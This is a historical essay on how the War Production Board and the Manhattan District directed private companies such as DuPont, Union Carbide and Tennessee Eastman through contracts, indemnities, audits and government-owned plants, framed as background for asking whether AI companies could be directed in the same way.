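# How the Manhattan Project and the War Production Board directed private companies, and whether AI companies could be directed the same way

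## The agencies, the firms and the ways a state can direct them

Between 1940 and 1946 the United States government turned much of American industry to war production while leaving the companies in private hands. The War Production Board (WPB), a civilian agency, controlled industrial production from January 1942 to November 1945. Its officials decided which goods factories had to stop making, which orders came first and who received scarce metal. The Manhattan District, part of the US Army Corps of Engineers, existed only to develop the atomic bomb, and it hired chemical, engineering and electrical companies to build and run the plants. By the end of the war it had spent about $2.2 billion on plants, towns and university research, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a US Department of Energy history (Gosling 2010).

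Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, estimates that American munitions output at its peak, in late 1943 and early 1944, almost equalled that of all allies and enemies combined. He does not regard this as a miracle, since the country had abundant raw materials, a large skilled workforce and two oceans between its factories and enemy bombers. How much credit the agencies deserve is also in dispute. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, suggest that munitions came slowly at first simply because factories take time to build, and that markets did much of the coordination that historians usually credit to planners. High output therefore does not prove that any particular means of control worked.

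The same history bears on whether a state that wanted one large AI project could direct AI companies through contracts, orders and allocations, as the wartime agencies did, or would have to take them over. These companies are separately owned, and they design or make AI processors, rent out data centres or develop AI models.

### From the War Resources Board to the Civilian Production Administration

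In 1920 Congress made the Assistant Secretary of War responsible for planning industrial mobilization, and between 1930 and 1939 military planners wrote four versions of an Industrial Mobilization Plan. The last version would have put one administrator above every other wartime agency, but President Franklin Roosevelt did not adopt it. Gropman argues that this was because Roosevelt needed organised labour, farm leaders and influential supporters of the New Deal, who opposed the plan, and big industrialists, who disliked government control. The government's powers over industry grew instead through a series of agencies, most a little stronger than the one before.

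The first agency, the War Resources Board, lasted from 9 August to 24 November 1939, according to the National Archives' *Records of the War Production Board*. It could only study the military's plan and give advice. Edward Stettinius of United States Steel chaired it, and its lack of members from labour or agriculture drew immediate complaints. Roosevelt closed it and kept its report secret.

When Germany attacked the Low Countries and France in May 1940, Roosevelt revived the Advisory Commission to the Council of National Defense under a 1916 law that was still in force, so he needed no new vote in Congress. The Commission's seven members could advise and persuade but not give orders, and they had no chairman. They also often lacked basic information. For example, Roosevelt wanted industry to tool up for 50,000 aircraft a year, but nobody told the Commission which types. Even so, two of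 its people devised a rule that let companies write off the cost of new munitions plants over five years, and the Senate Finance Committee passed it by 11 votes to 10 in July 1940.

The Office of Production Management followed in January 1941, under William Knudsen, the president of General Motors, and Sidney Hillman, a union leader. It could put defence orders ahead of civilian ones for particular materials, starting with aluminium in March 1941, but it never controlled civilian production as a whole. Manufacturers kept competing for steel to make cars and refrigerators, and many preferred this to government work.

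In August 1941 Roosevelt created the Supply Priorities and Allocations Board, which could decide how to divide materials between military and civilian uses. That October it stopped nonessential building and told manufacturers to take copper out of almost all civilian products. Its chain of command was absurdly circular. Knudsen sat on the Board and so outranked its executive director, Donald Nelson, a former Sears executive. But Nelson passed the Board's decisions down to Knudsen's Office of Production Management, and so outranked Knudsen.

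Roosevelt merged both bodies into the WPB on 16 January 1942, less than six weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and made Nelson its chairman. The other members only advised him. The WPB could compel any producer in the country to accept war orders, requisition property and allocate materials and production facilities. One of Nelson's first orders ended car production, and the last wartime car left the line on 10 February 1942. The order affected more than 1,000 primary contractors and about half a million workers, and it freed for war work an industry that had been using 80 per cent of the country's rubber.

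On paper this was close to the single authority that the pre-war planners had wanted, but Nelson gave part of it away. In March and April 1942 he agreed that the Army and the Navy could place munitions orders without prior approval from the WPB, so his agency controlled the supply of materials much more firmly than the demand for them. A Senate committee under Harry Truman later blamed many of his difficulties on that choice. Landon-Lane and Rockoff doubt that he had an alternative, because the WPB did not yet have the staff to judge the enormous number of contracts coming from the military. Gropman also doubts it, because the armed services had bought their own weapons since the eighteenth century and would have fought to keep doing so.

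From May 1943 the Office of War Mobilization could settle disputes between the WPB, the armed services and the other war agencies, which until then only Roosevelt could do. The Civilian Production Administration replaced the WPB in November 1945 and could keep or lift the remaining controls while industry returned to peacetime work.

### The military side

The Army and Navy Munitions Board was older than all of these. The two services set it up in 1922 to plan wartime buying together, and it surveyed factories as part of that work. The surveys proved useful, since more than 90 per cent of the ordnance contracts that the services negotiated during the war went to companies on the survey lists. Its raw material forecasts were much worse. It estimated that an army of four million would need 25,000 tons of copper in the first two years of war, but the true figure was nearly a million. During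 1942 the Munitions Board set priorities for all Army and Navy contracts, and late that year its members moved into the WPB.

The Army Service Forces, formed in March 1942 under another name, was the Army's supply and procurement command. The Manhattan District belonged to it on the Army's organisation chart. Y-12 (2012), the nuclear weapons site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, has published a letter of thanks from the District to the engineering firm Stone & Webster, dated 6 August 1945. The letterhead has "Army Service Forces" above "Manhattan District".

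The District dates from 13 August 1942. The Army took over the bomb from civilian scientists mainly for secrecy and for the Corps of Engineers' experience in construction. The first district engineer, Colonel James Marshall, moved cautiously and put off buying the site in Tennessee. On 17 September the Army put Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, in charge of the whole project. Within two days he had acted to buy the site and secured a higher priority rating, a grade that determined how soon suppliers filled an order. A Military Policy Committee with members from the Army, the Navy and the government's science office oversaw the work. Gosling compares the District to a large construction company that bought land, let contracts and hired subcontractors, except that it put hundreds of millions of dollars into unproven processes, in secret.

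### Three routes to bomb material

An atomic bomb needs a material whose atoms split and release neutrons fast enough to sustain an explosive chain reaction. Uranium-235 works, but it makes up only about one part in 140 of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical and only slightly heavier, so no chemical process can separate the two. The Manhattan District worked on two physical methods of separating them and one method that avoided the need for separation.

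Electromagnetic separation turns uranium into a beam of charged particles and sends it through a magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter atoms more sharply, so the beam splits into two streams, each caught by a separate receiver. A single instrument of 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to collect one gram of uranium-235. Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley improved the method, and the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge used it on a large scale, with 96 tanks in each of the first magnet assemblies, or "racetracks". The magnets needed more copper than the Army could spare, so it borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury to wind the coils.

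Gaseous diffusion works by pumping uranium hexafluoride, a highly corrosive gas, against a thin metal barrier with millions of microscopic holes. Molecules containing the lighter uranium pass through a little more easily, so each pass makes the gas very slightly richer in it. Engineers therefore designed the K-25 plant at Oak Ridge to repeat the process through about 3,000 stages. The plant was a third built before anyone had a suitable barrier.

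The plutonium route starts with uranium-238, the common form of uranium. Inside a reactor (then called a "pile"), splitting uranium-235 atoms release neutrons, and some of these strike uranium-238 and turn it, in steps, into plutonium. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can extract it from the used uranium, though the radiation forces them to work by remote control. Enrico Fermi's team achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction in Chicago on 2 December 1942, at a power of half a watt. The design for the production reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, called for 200 tons of uranium, 1,200 tons of graphite and 75,000 gallons of cooling water a minute.

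On 12 November 1942, before Fermi's pile had run, the Military Policy Committee moved three methods towards full-scale plants and dropped a fourth, the centrifuge. Groves would rather pay for several approaches than lose time finding the best. The uranium plants soon became parts of one process. In late summer 1943 the project's leaders stopped expecting K-25 to enrich uranium fully and planned to send its half-enriched product to Y-12. When problems with K-25's barrier, a metal sheet, lowered expectations further, engineers had to redesign equipment at Y-12 to take much weaker material. One company's trouble with the barrier thus made extra work for another company eleven miles away, and only the Manhattan District was in a position to make both adjust.

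### The main companies

Most of this work went to industrial companies rather than to the laboratories that had invented the processes. The physicists in Chicago were disappointed to learn that a private firm would build and operate the plutonium plants, but they had never run anything of that size. For the enrichment plants, Groves usually had one company do the design, another run the plant and others supply the machinery. The table draws mainly on Gosling and on the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Corporate Partners* (2014).

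| Company | Site | Task | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont | X-10 at Oak Ridge; Hanford | Built the experimental reactor and the pilot separation plant at X-10; built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford | Agreed to build a separation plant in October 1942; broke ground at X-10 in February 1943 |
| Union Carbide | K-25, Oak Ridge | Ran the gaseous diffusion plant; a subsidiary bought uranium ore | From 1943 |
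| Tennessee Eastman | Y-12, Oak Ridge | Ran the electromagnetic plant | Joined by mid-January 1943 |
| Kellex, an offshoot of the engineering firm M. W. Kellogg | New York, for K-25 | Designed the diffusion plant and its final barrier | Kellogg's studies began in 1942; improved barrier in November 1943 |
| Stone & Webster | Y-12, Oak Ridge | Designed and built the electromagnetic plant | Plans agreed in December 1942; broke ground in February 1943 |
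| General Electric | Supplier to Y-12 | Electrical equipment | From January 1943 |
| Westinghouse | Supplier to Y-12 | Worked on a model centrifuge, then made parts for the electromagnetic plant | Centrifuge dropped in November 1942; Y-12 parts from January 1943 |
| Allis-Chalmers | Supplier to Y-12 | Electromagnetic equipment; took back faulty magnet coils for cleaning | From January 1943; coils returned in December 1943 |
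| Chrysler | Detroit, for K-25 | Made the diffusers, the vessels that held the barrier | From 1943 |

Most of these companies already had heavy war work. DuPont was making explosives, and its managers told Groves in the autumn of 1942 that producing plutonium in quantity by 1945 was possible but unlikely. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says the companies often came in "kicking and screaming". They nevertheless signed contracts, and they kept their own managers and were still owned by their shareholders.

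### The company, the plant and the order book

People who speak of a government "taking control" of an industry can mean any of three arrangements, which give the state quite different powers.

A state can nationalize a company, which means owning it, appointing its directors and deciding what the whole organization does, including its research, staff and commercial business. American mobilization did not depend on nationalization, but a law of June 1940 allowed a partial form of it by letting the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a government lender, buy shares in companies in order to produce strategic materials or expand plants.

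A state can own a plant without controlling the company that runs it. The government paid for K-25 and owned it, while Union Carbide supplied the managers and hired the workers. Ownership lets officials decide what happens at the plant, halt work there or, in principle, bring in another operator, but it gives them no say over what the operator does elsewhere. The government also still depends on the operator's skill, because it owns only the plant.

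A state can also control a company's order book, meaning which customers it serves, in what order, and what materials it may buy to do so. The WPB worked mainly in this way. Its officials could stop production of one product, give another priority and cut off metal for a third, all in factories that the government did not own and whose owners might never have sought a government contract. Controlling orders lets a state direct much more of an economy than owning plants does, and it costs less. But it gives the state less control over each company. An official can use this power to make a manufacturer deliver pumps to Oak Ridge first, but it is not enough on its own to make the company's engineers invent a better pump.

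These arrangements could overlap in a single company. DuPont belonged to its shareholders throughout the war, but it ran a government plant at Hanford, and its own factories had to follow the WPB's rules on orders and materials like everyone else's. The government stopped car production with one order to an industry that already knew how to make cars, but nobody in 1942 knew how to make plutonium by the kilogram. DuPont's managers had good reason to ask who would pay if the attempt failed, and Groves had to settle that in the contract.

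## Contracts that paid all costs and a fixed fee

A government can buy boots from the lowest bidder because bootmakers know roughly what leather and labour cost, but DuPont's managers had no such knowledge of plutonium. The government and DuPont listed what they did not know in a September 1943 memorandum, which appears in the B Reactor Museum Association's *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*. The plant was supposed to make about a pound of plutonium a day, while all the plutonium anyone had made for research by then came to about four-millionths of a pound.

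The engineering was just as uncertain. Each reactor would have about 1,500 aluminium tubes holding uranium and cooling water, and if as few as 15 of the most critically placed tubes failed, the whole reactor might stop working. Radioactivity could then make repairs impossible for months. Nobody knew whether the by-products of the reaction would build up and stop it. DuPont was building a small pilot reactor at Oak Ridge, but it had to design the Hanford reactors at the same time, so it could learn little from the pilot.

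A company that offers a fixed price for such a job risks a large loss. Suppose its managers think the work is equally likely to cost $100 million or $300 million. The company needs a price of $200 million to break even on average, and at that price it loses $100 million if the work costs $300 million. The government pays $200 million even if the work costs only $100 million. A cautious company would ask for more than $200 million or refuse the work.

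A fixed-price contract also needs a fixed description of the work. The government and DuPont expected to change the design as research results came in, and the Hanford contract eventually had thirteen supplements and eleven change orders, according to Hagley's archive guide, *DuPont Company Manhattan Project records*. Under a fixed price, each significant change could have led to a new dispute over money.

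### A $30 million overrun under three contracts

Suppose a company and an agency agree that a plant should cost $100 million and that a fair profit is 4 per cent, or $4 million. If the plant ends up costing $130 million, who pays the extra $30 million depends on the contract.

| Contract | Government pays | Company's result | What one more dollar of cost does to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of $104m | $104m | Loses $26m | Loses a dollar |
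| Cost plus 4 per cent of actual cost | $135.2m | Earns $5.2m | Gains four cents |
| Cost plus a fixed fee of $4m | $134m | Earns $4m | Neither gains nor loses |

Under the percentage contract, the company earns $1.2 million more because the job went badly. The fixed fee removes that reward, and the profit falls from 4 per cent of cost to about 3.1 per cent. But the fixed fee saves the government only $1.2 million, because the government pays the whole $30 million overrun under either contract.

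The fixed fee does not reward thrift either. If the plant had cost $90 million, a company with a fixed price would have earned $14 million, while a company with a fixed fee would still have earned $4 million. The company also has a reason to inflate the cost estimate before the work starts, since the parties usually set the fee as a share of it. At 4 per cent, raising the estimate from $100 million to $120 million adds $800,000 to the fee.

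### The law that allowed negotiation

In peacetime, federal agencies generally had to advertise for bids and hire the lowest qualified bidder. Competitive bidding was useless for a secret plant that perhaps only one company could build. From July 1940, Congress let the War Department negotiate contracts directly. The First War Powers Act of December 1941 went further, letting the President authorise agencies to make and change contracts without regard to the ordinary rules whenever he thought it would help the war effort. Roosevelt gave this power to the War Department, the Navy Department and the Maritime Commission in Executive Order 9001, on 27 December 1941.

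Congress barred agencies from using the power to pay a company a fee set as a percentage of its costs, a type of contract that had had a bad reputation since the First World War. Contracts that paid costs plus a fixed fee remained legal, and the order capped the fee at 7 per cent of the estimated cost.

DuPont's contract for Hanford named this law as its legal basis, according to Aerospace Corporation's *Authority Review* (1985), a study for the Department of Energy. The company still wanted proof that the Army officers it was dealing with had the power to sign. Kenneth Nichols, who succeeded James Marshall as district engineer, said in an interview published by Voices of the Manhattan Project that his staff looked for their authority and found that what they had was not enough to satisfy DuPont. On 17 April 1944 the Under Secretary of War gave Groves, in effect, the Secretary's full war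 powers over contracts, backdated to 1 September 1942. Nichols thought it "rather interesting" that the District had operated for almost two years without finding out what authority it had.

### How DuPont came to sign

The Army drew DuPont in by small steps. In August 1942 Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, suggested the company for a pilot plant that would separate plutonium from uranium, according to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*. That August and September, DuPont lent chemical engineers to Chicago, knowing only that the work had great military importance. On 3 October it signed a letter contract to help design the separation plant, still without learning what the plant was for. (A letter contract is a short provisional agreement that lets a company start work, and be repaid for it, before lawyers finish the full contract.)

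Groves wanted much more from DuPont. On 31 October he told its officials that the reactors and separation plants were beyond any other company's capacity and that the outcome of the war might depend on their answer. They hesitated because the physics was far outside their experience and the company was already short of technical staff. Walter Carpenter, DuPont's president, later said in an interview quoted in the Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spotlight* that the job had looked "about equivalent to perpetual motion".

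Carpenter also worried about the company's reputation. DuPont had supplied 40 per cent of the smokeless powder that the Allies used in the First World War, and critics later called it a "merchant of death" that had encouraged the war for profit. Carpenter considered the charge baseless but expected to hear it again if DuPont made money from a new weapon.

In November DuPont sent some of its best engineers to Chicago. They reported grave difficulties but no obviously fatal obstacle, and on 10 November the executives met Groves and Compton at the company's headquarters in Wilmington, Delaware. Despite the poor odds they gave for 1945, the executives did not withdraw but suggested that the government first compare plutonium with the other routes to a bomb. The government set up a committee of five to do this and borrowed three of its members from DuPont, so the company learned an unusual amount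 about the project before committing itself.

Groves issued a letter of intent on 1 December 1942, the day before Fermi's reactor first ran. The letter acknowledged that DuPont had "no experience or special knowledge in the field of this project" and would depend on the War Department's data, so the company took no responsibility for their accuracy. The government would pay for all the work and cover any resulting loss.

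Carpenter then asked for no profit and no patent rights, although the Army was willing to pay more, and Groves's staff wrote a new letter on those terms. After the committee reported in December, the government asked again, the company repeated that it lacked experience, and the government insisted. DuPont signed on 21 December. The full contract followed on 6 November 1943 and applied retroactively from 3 October 1942, the date of the company's first letter contract. Until then, the government repaid DuPont for its employees' salaries at the rates the company was already paying.

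Like DuPont, the Cleveland firm Harshaw Chemical started first and settled the details later. It received a letter contract from the War Department in January 1944 and a full contract that May, according to documents released by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

The lawyers set the fee at one dollar rather than zero "for purely legal reasons", Groves wrote in his memoir, and any other profit would go back to the government. In 1950, Time magazine put the cost of the Hanford plant at $350 million. If the parties had estimated that sum at the start, a 4 per cent fee would have been $14 million. DuPont gave up a profit of about that size to protect its reputation, and it could afford to because the government had taken on the risk of a much larger loss.

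### Damage that no insurer would cover

The indemnity was probably worth more to DuPont than any fee. The September 1943 memorandum describes an accident in which the cooling water stops for a few seconds and the safety devices fail. Water in the central tubes starts to boil within three seconds, the reaction speeds up as the water leaves, and the reactor may burst or burn and spread radioactive smoke over the surrounding country. Carpenter called the conceivable losses "appalling", and a claim on that scale could have ruined the company.

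In a passage from his memoir *Now It Can Be Told*, quoted in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial* (2025), Groves explained why ordinary insurance was impossible. Insurers share large risks with other insurers, so arranging coverage would have meant telling many people about the project. Even with full disclosure, no insurer could have worked out a premium, because nobody knew what the hazards were, how likely they were, when an injury might show itself, or how much damage a disaster would do. Groves had in mind the women who painted luminous watch dials during the First World War, whose illnesses appeared only years later.

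The government therefore promised to cover DuPont against losses "of any kind and for any cause whatsoever" arising from the work, including injuries, deaths and the cost of lawsuits. For claims short of a major catastrophe, it set up a special fund under DuPont's control, so that money would still be available many years later. Government officials had to approve each claim before payment.

The protection also extended to smaller firms. The University of Chicago's subcontractors agreed to be bound by the university's contract with the government, including its indemnity, although the contract was secret and they could not read it. DuPont's subcontractors had only implied protection. Some of these firms rolled or machined uranium without being told about the hazards. Four decades later, Aerospace Corporation cited the indemnities as a main reason the Department of Energy had authority to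 clean up such sites, so the government was still paying for its 1942 promise.

### Roosevelt's approval

The better evidence suggests that Roosevelt persuaded DuPont through a letter, though one Nuclear Museum account says he settled the matter by telephoning the company's president. Groves recalled that Vannevar Bush, who headed the government's wartime science office, wrote to Roosevelt at DuPont's request, explaining that the United States had taken responsibility for the hazards. Roosevelt initialled the letter, and DuPont received a copy. DuPont's files contain a copy of a letter from Bush to Roosevelt, which Hagley dates to March 1943 and describes as showing the President's approval of the contract arrangements.

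DuPont had signed three months before that date, so the letter confirmed the bargain and cannot have brought it about. Carpenter and Crawford Greenewalt, the engineer who later became DuPont's president, both recalled how the company was persuaded, and neither mentioned a call in the passages quoted in the museum's own *Spotlight*. Carpenter said Groves had insisted that the President and his advisers wanted the project to go ahead. The September 1943 memorandum, which follows the negotiation month by month, does not mention a call either. Roosevelt may have telephoned at some point, but the surviving account from the time explains DuPont's agreement without a call. Groves passed on the President's wishes, and DuPont later obtained them in writing.

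The company used the same method in 1950, when the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over from the Manhattan District, asked it to build new reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina. Greenewalt would not agree without a letter from President Truman confirming that the project was vital to national security.

### Thirty-three cents, and the end of the contract

In the same part of his memoir, Groves writes that the government paid DuPont its dollar soon after Japan surrendered in 1945. Government auditors objected because the contract had not yet run its full term, and asked the company to return 33 cents, which DuPont's officers found very funny. *Time* reported in October 1950 that the government had paid the dollar only the month before, because the contract had taken so long to terminate. At least one of these accounts must be incomplete. Groves was closer to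 the contract, but he published his version in 1962, while *Time* was reporting recent news. A part payment followed by a later settlement would fit both accounts, though neither mentions one.

DuPont did keep its more important promise, Carpenter's statement that the company did not intend to stay in the atomic weapons business. In September 1945 it was asking Groves to find another operator for Hanford, though it agreed to stay until 31 October 1946. Groves called the decision to leave "most unfortunate from the government's standpoint", and Robert Patterson, by then Secretary of War, pleaded with Carpenter to continue. Carpenter declined, and General Electric took over.

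So the government could pay every cost, own the patents and carry the risk, and still be unable to keep DuPont. DuPont returned in 1950 for the hydrogen bomb programme at Savannah River, again for a fee of one dollar and with all patents going to the government. According to *Time*, DuPont was reluctant partly because the government had filed three antitrust suits to break it up. DuPont ran the plant until 1989.

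### What Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman earned

DuPont's one-dollar fee was unusual, since the other big operators accepted ordinary fees. Union Carbide received $75,000 a month to run K-25, and $96,000 once it also took on K-27, an extension of the plant.

Tennessee Eastman, which ran the electromagnetic plant, was even less eager than DuPont at first. When Groves telephoned its general manager, James White, on Christmas Eve 1942, White declined because his company had only about 6,500 employees and was already stretched. He agreed within three weeks. The contract paid the company a fee of $22,500 a month, plus $7,500 for each of the first seven racetracks and $4,000 for each further one. With seven racetracks, the fee came to $75,000 a month, the same as Carbide's original fee.

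Unlike a percentage contract, the formula paid Eastman nothing extra for spending more on each racetrack. It paid more if Eastman operated more equipment, which officers could count. But the fee did not depend on how much uranium-235 Eastman produced, so the District had to rely on supervision and appeals to the company's pride to get good performance.

In both cases the government repaid the companies' costs, and the companies provided managers and skills. Carbide earned a fee of $900,000 a year with almost none of its own money at stake. That was a comfortable return for the risk it took, though small relative to the size of the plant.

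### Audits and the renegotiation of profits

If a government repays a company's costs, somebody has to check the bills. At Hanford, the Army's area engineer had a field audit section to do this. In the uranium metal programme, a government contracting officer had to approve any DuPont order of $2,000 or more. For large contracts, Nichols required one person to sign and a more senior person to approve. He signed contracts above $5 million himself and took them to Groves for approval. For smaller ones, a subordinate signed and Nichols approved.

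Auditors can check whether a company spent the money and whether the contract allowed it, but they cannot easily tell whether a better engineer would have spent half as much, especially on a plant with nothing to compare it with. The 33 cents is an example of what they could check, because the rule was clear and the arithmetic was simple.

Fixed-price contracts had the opposite problem. When a factory started making a new tank or gun, officials set the price from early estimates. As workers learned the job and output rose, the cost of each unit fell. If a company charged $104 for a unit it expected to cost $100, and the cost then fell to $80, its profit would rise from $4 to $24 without any unusual skill on its part.

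Congress responded in April 1942 with what became known as the Renegotiation Act, which required agencies to put a renegotiation clause in war contracts above $100,000. Once the real costs were known, officials reviewed a company's profits on its war work and could make it return whatever they judged excessive. In the example, they might have let the company keep $10 of its $24. Over the war, companies gave back roughly $10 billion before tax, though the excess-profits tax, which reached 95 per cent, would have taken much of it anyway.

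Renegotiation brought the fixed-price contract closer to cost plus a fee. A company still bore its own losses but could no longer count on keeping its gains, so it had less reason to cut costs. Congress later told officials to take a company's efficiency into account, so they, like the auditors, had to judge how well a company had run its factory.

### Does paying all costs reward waste?

The usual complaint about cost-plus contracts is that a company spending someone else's money will spend too much. This is true when the fee is a percentage of cost, which is why Congress banned that form. A fixed fee reduces the problem but does not remove it. The company earns nothing by wasting money, but it does not pay for the waste either, and it may like having more staff, better equipment or an easier life.

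Nichols saw this with housing at Oak Ridge. Everybody wanted more houses for their employees, but he thought there were enough. He asked Groves to order him in writing to build no more without Groves's personal approval, so that he could refuse without souring his relations with the contractors. The order held back the contractors' demands, but it also caused a shortage, which Nichols discovered later, and Groves had to authorise 2,000 more houses.

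The District avoided paying all costs where it could. It bought the houses a thousand at a time, with six to eight builders bidding. One common type cost $6,691, and the cheapest temporary houses cost $1,897 each. The Manhattan District's official history of construction at Hanford (1946) describes a similar policy of competitive purchasing wherever possible, across about 47,000 purchase orders placed by DuPont and some 7,200 by the government. The government paid DuPont's costs for its own work on the reactors, but many of the goods and services that went into them came from firms that had competed on price. This is strong evidence that officers understood the weakness of cost-plus contracts and limited them to the work that needed them.

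DuPont also had reasons not to prolong the work. Its engineers were scarce, and those at Hanford were unavailable for its other war work and for the commercial business it wanted to return to. A company with idle staff and no better prospects would have had less reason to finish promptly.

The evidence against cost-plus contracts is stronger after the war. The Atomic Energy Commission kept the District's system even as the wartime urgency faded, and *Economy in Government Contracting*, a 1963 article, describes contracts as the core of how it operated. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported a dispute with the government over severance pay at Savannah River, in which the company's side argued that the government had promised in 1950 to pay all costs, including severance. Lynch and Steele wrote in *Hanford*, a 1994 newspaper investigation, that private companies held most of the money and power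 there "with no financial risk and little oversight".

Officials then tried paying for results. The Department of Energy's inspector general examined the incentive fees paid at Hanford in 1995 and found that the programme had not always made the best use of the money, and that at least one fee was excessive for the work. To reward a contractor for beating a target, an official has to know what a reasonable target is. Nobody knew that for a plutonium works in 1943, and it was evidently still hard to judge half a century later.

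No one can say how much DuPont wasted at Hanford, because no other company built the same plant at a fixed price. Without a contract that paid all costs, DuPont would realistically have refused the work in December 1942, or asked for a price high enough to cover a disaster whose cost its own engineers could not estimate. Paying all costs was the cheaper choice, and it got the work started within weeks. The case for paying all costs is much weaker for a plant that has been running for twenty years, when the operator's costs are well known and there is time to look for another bidder.

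## Government-owned plants run by private companies

The government could look for another operator at Hanford because it owned the plant. Private companies stayed with their shareholders during the war, but the government paid for most of the new factories in the American war effort and usually kept legal ownership of those it had paid for.

### How much of the new plant was public

The government directly financed two thirds of the roughly $25 billion invested in industrial facilities during the Second World War, according to White (1949), in *Financing Industrial Expansion for War*. In 1917–19 it directly financed only about a tenth of $6 billion. White warns that the older figure is misleading, because officials in the First World War often let a company add the cost of a new factory to the price of the goods it sold to the Army. Taxpayers then paid for the factory, and the company kept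 it. The two wars therefore differed at least as much in who owned the new plants as in who paid for them.

Time's *Who Owns the U.S. War Plant?* put the government's share higher, at about 85 per cent, ranging from 41 per cent in petroleum to 99.6 per cent in explosives. It counted plant contracted for by the time shortages of materials were ending the expansion, while White's figure covers money spent over the whole war, so two thirds is the safer number. The government's share was well above average in the aircraft industry, at almost 90 per cent of the cost of expansion and conversion, according to *Expansion of Aircraft Production* in the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*.

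Much of this money went through the armed services, which built plants from their own budgets. These included the Manhattan District's plants and many of the factories that made guns and ammunition. The War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945) describes the gun and ammunition factories as largely service-operated.

The other main channel was the Defense Plant Corporation, a subsidiary of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), the government's lender. The Defense Plant Corporation authorised almost $9 billion of projects between August 1940 and the end of 1945, according to the RFC's chairman, Henderson, in *Construction Activities of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation*. That was about half of all federal spending authorised for industrial plants. More than a third of its total went to factories for aircraft, engines and parts.

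*When the Government Owned Factories*, a recent history of the Corporation in American Affairs, credits it with roughly two thirds of all new capacity. This seems too high, since the article's own total for the Corporation, $9.2 billion, is little more than a third of White's $25 billion. The article may have counted the whole federal share as the Corporation's. By the end of the war, the Corporation owned between 10 and 12 per cent of the country's industrial capacity. Its plants accounted for 96 per cent of synthetic rubber production and 90 per cent of magnesium.

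### Why companies did not want to build for themselves

In June 1940 William Knudsen, then on the Advisory Commission, asked the RFC to lend the aircraft manufacturer Curtiss-Wright the full cost of an engine plant near Cincinnati, at 3 per cent interest. The company would repay the loan only from its engine sales to the Army and Navy, at $800 for each engine sold, and would own the plant after the war. It would contribute only the land. Clifford Durr, an RFC lawyer, thought this far too generous. His superiors approved the loan, but Curtiss-Wright turned it down.

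The limit on profits probably mattered more in this refusal than the general fear among aircraft companies that orders would stop long before they had paid for their new plants. Curtiss-Wright had less reason for that fear because it had not pledged its own credit. Congress had just cut the profit limit on aircraft contracts from 12 to 8 per cent, and the $800 per engine would have made the company's profits look larger than they were.

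Aircraft makers said they would need sixteen to twenty years to write off a new factory under existing tax rules, while the emergency might end in two. Seven weeks after Congress voted $400 million for 4,000 planes, the War Department had signed contracts for only 33 of them. Steelmakers had the same worry. Eugene Grace of Bethlehem Steel said that new plants would have no commercial value, so "we are not warranted in spending our stockholders' money" on them.

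Officials first tried to get private companies and banks to finance new plants. Under the Emergency Plant Facilities contract, a company or its bank paid for a plant and the government repaid the cost in sixty monthly instalments. The company could then buy the government's interest at cost less depreciation or leave the plant to the government. But repayment could not begin until the company had finished building and obtained a certificate, and until then neither the company nor its bank could be sure of being repaid. The government approved only $342 million of plant under these contracts.

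The five-year tax write-off did better, and companies used it for about $6.5 billion of facilities. Most of the projects were small, however, and those that the War Department certified cost less than $300,000 on average. A faster write-off reduces a company's tax bill while it is making profits, but the factory may still have no customers afterwards. Hans Klagsbrunn, Durr's deputy, said that the write-off had shortened the period of risk but had not eliminated the risk.

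### How a Defense Plant Corporation lease worked

Durr argued that if the government paid for the plants, it should own them and lease them to companies that already knew how to run such plants. The RFC set up the Defense Plant Corporation on this principle on 22 August 1940.

A project's sponsor, most often the War Department or the WPB, first decided what plant it needed and which company should run it. The Corporation then signed a lease with that company. The company usually designed the plant, hired the builders and ordered the machines, while the Corporation paid the bills and took title. This let a small staff, many of them lawyers, handle thousands of projects. They aimed to act on each request within 24 hours.

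In about 70 per cent of cases, the sponsor paid part of the cost at once and promised the rest if Congress later provided funds, an arrangement called a "take-out agreement". American Affairs says that this let a sponsor fund up to two and a half times as much with the same budget, paying as little as $40 at the start for each $100 of plant. At the end of 1945 the sponsors still owed about $2 billion.

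The Corporation signed its first lease in September 1940 with the car maker Packard, which was to make 800 Rolls-Royce aircraft engines a month. Britain would take two engines for every one the United States took, so it paid $16 million for two thirds of the equipment, and the Corporation paid the other $8 million. Packard bought the machines, the Corporation owned its share of them, and Packard paid a rent of $1,500 for each engine it delivered to the American government. Packard could add that rent to the price of the engine but could charge nothing else for the use of the machines.

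Packard could also buy the equipment, but only all of it. The price was the original cost plus 4 per cent interest a year, minus either 10 per cent depreciation a year or the rent already paid, whichever was smaller. After five years, the $8 million cost plus simple interest would have come to $9.6 million, and subtracting depreciation would have left a price of $5.6 million. To buy the equipment, Packard would have had to pay this even if it had run at full output and paid rent of $4.8 million a year, or $24 million in total, which was three times what the equipment had cost the Corporation. If orders had stopped after Packard had paid only $1 million in rent, the price would have been $8.6 million. These terms kept Packard from using the lease to get a factory for almost nothing, as companies often had in 1917 and 1918.

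The American government was in effect paying this rent to itself through the price of the engines, and later leases often reflected this. *Policies Governing Private Financing of Emergency Facilities* (Allen, 1944) describes an early standard form under which a company paid $1 a year and the government kept title. When the lease ended, the Army or Navy had the first right to keep the plant. If neither wanted it, the company could buy it, and if the company declined, the government kept it. Companies that sold much of their output to customers other than the government paid a real rent. A third type of rent, based on depreciation, stopped companies in government factories from undercutting rivals that had built their own.

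Companies liked this arrangement because it removed the risk they feared most, owning a factory nobody needed. They still bore the ordinary risks of running the factory, and they had a chance to buy it if peacetime demand was good. For some very large projects, the government took on the operating risk as well. Private firms ran the $200 million Geneva steel plant in Utah and about $700 million worth of synthetic rubber plants for the RFC's account, much as Union Carbide ran K-25 for the Army.

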